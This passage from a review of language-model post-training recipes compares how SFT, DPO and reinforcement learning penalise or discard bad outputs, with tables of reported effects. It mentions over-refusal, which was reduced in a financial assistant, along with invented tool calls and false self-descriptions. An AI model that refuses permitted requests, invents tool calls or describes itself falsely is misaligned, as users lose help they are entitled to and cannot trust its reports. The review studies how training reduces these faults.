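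As with the closely rated pairs of Pang and colleagues, this does not count against near-misses, which are wrong however good they look.

### Discarding and penalising in one recipe

The recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* alternates between penalising wrong answers and discarding them. An earlier version, trained by reinforcement learning without SFT, produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek's developers therefore began with SFT on thousands of readable examples. They then used reinforcement learning that penalised wrong answers and rewarded reasoning in the intended language. Next, they discarded wrong answers for the round of SFT described earlier. A final stage of reinforcement learning penalised wrong answers again. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this stage as a mixture of reasoning problems and rewards based on general preferences.

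Olmo 3's training stages follow a simpler order. The table shows the average score on ten tests after each stage of training its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model before DPO is a slightly different version from the one in the earlier comparison.

| Stage | Data | Use of wrong or worse answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | About 2.3 million examples, many written by stronger models | Discarded where a check can detect them | 70.1 |
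| DPO | A pool of 200,000 pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | The weaker model's answer penalised | 72.7 |
| RLVR | About 105,000 prompts, answered by the model itself | Answers that score below the group average penalised | 74.1 |

The Olmo team also skipped DPO and ran RLVR directly after SFT, which gave 71.9. DPO therefore still helped when another stage with penalties followed, although each figure comes from a single run. DPO lowered entropy but raised pass@k on competition mathematics for up to 32 attempts.

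*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows two other families of models, including Tülu 3, through their training stages and finds that each stage concentrated more probability on the first token of the answer. It attributes the models' confidence, even about obscure subjects, to the unlimited margin in DPO. But SFT also concentrated probability, so penalties cannot be the only cause.

### Reports on particular behaviours

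It is hard to tell from average scores whether a recipe removed a specific fault, but some reports name the faults they address. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) covers invented tool calls and needlessly long reasoning. *ToolRLA* (2026) describes a financial services assistant that must avoid language such as implied recommendations. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains small sets of extra weights that make a model describe behaviours it has learned, and tries to prevent false descriptions. *One Byte, One Token* (2026), a small project, addresses repetition.

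| Unwanted behaviour | Stage and data | Use of bad outputs | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tool calls | DPO | Penalised | From 1.25% to 0% in one setting |
| Long reasoning | Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers | Longer answers score lower | Length down 30% with no loss of accuracy |
| Non-compliant financial language | DPO on 2,038 pairs labelled by compliance officers | Penalised | Over-refusal of 8%, later reduced to 1.5% |
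| False self-descriptions | SFT, then DPO | Penalised in the second stage | More accurate descriptions, including on new kinds of test |
| Repetition | SFT on clean samples, then DPO | Discarded, then penalised | Pushing repetition down further also removed reasoning |

The length control in *Nemotron 3 Nano* compares answers to the same prompt. If three answers have reasoning of 100, 200 and 300 tokens, their scores change by +0.25, 0 and −0.25. A similar adjustment applies to the length of the answer itself. Short answers of high quality can earn a further bonus, so the model does not benefit from being brief and wrong. The Olmo team instead reduced wordiness through the data, by limiting the difference in length between the preferred and rejected answers in their chat pairs to 100 tokens, so that DPO would not teach the model that longer answers are better.

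*ToolRLA* treated over-refusal by adding about 300 pairs in which a helpful answer was preferred to an overcautious one. It also raised β from 0.1 to 0.2, which holds the model closer to its starting point. Over-refusal fell to 1.5%, but the two changes were made together, so it is unclear which one worked. The result suggests that penalties need examples from both sides of the boundary between answering and refusing.

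*Introspection Adapters* compares two adapters trained on identical data, only one of which went through DPO after SFT. This is the cleanest design among these reports. The developers think DPO helped by suppressing plausible but false descriptions. However, the DPO adapter also had an extra stage of training, so a fairer control would have given the other adapter an equal amount of further SFT.

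The repetition project shows how penalising one behaviour can also discourage a useful one. The repetitive samples probably also contained long reasoning, so making them less likely discouraged both. Running SFT on clean samples before DPO restored the reasoning. In a separate attempt with only 218 pairs, DPO made repetition worse.

Other recipes describe a behaviour and the method used to train it, but do not isolate the method's effect. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) teaches safe behaviour through SFT on responses that follow an explicit policy on when to refuse, offer a helpline or answer only the harmless part of a request. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines preference-based reinforcement learning with training to abstain, a small penalty on reasoning length and an emphasis on language mixing, so an improvement in any one of these behaviours could come from several parts of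 the training.

### Why recipes are weak evidence about penalties

Successive training stages use different prompts, answers and amounts of computation, so a higher score after a stage with penalties does not show how much the penalties contributed. *Nemotron 3 Nano* addresses the difference in computation by comparing RLVR with a longer SFT run. In every area tested, RLVR applied after about three passes through the SFT data matched or beat SFT for about five passes, so more SFT on the same data was not a substitute. But RLVR also used new problems and the model's own answers, and neither run shows how well rewards alone would have done.

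Developers have practical reasons for leaving such gaps. Ettinger and colleagues found reinforcement learning too slow and expensive to test every combination of data and algorithm. They also chose some final versions partly by trying them and judging the answers informally. This is a sensible way to build a product, but the published sequence only shows that the parts worked together, without testing each one separately.

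Comparing scores between training stages can be misleading about the effect of penalties, as Olmo 3's safety results show. The 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning scored 92.1 after SFT, 88.9 after DPO and 89.5 after RLVR. The drop may be due to its DPO data, because many of the preferred answers came from Qwen3 32B, which scored only 81.6 on the same safety tests. The reasoning model of the same size rose from 64.8 to 65.3 to 68.8 over the same stages, and a longer run of RLVR took it to 83.6, even though the prompts for that run had no safety category.
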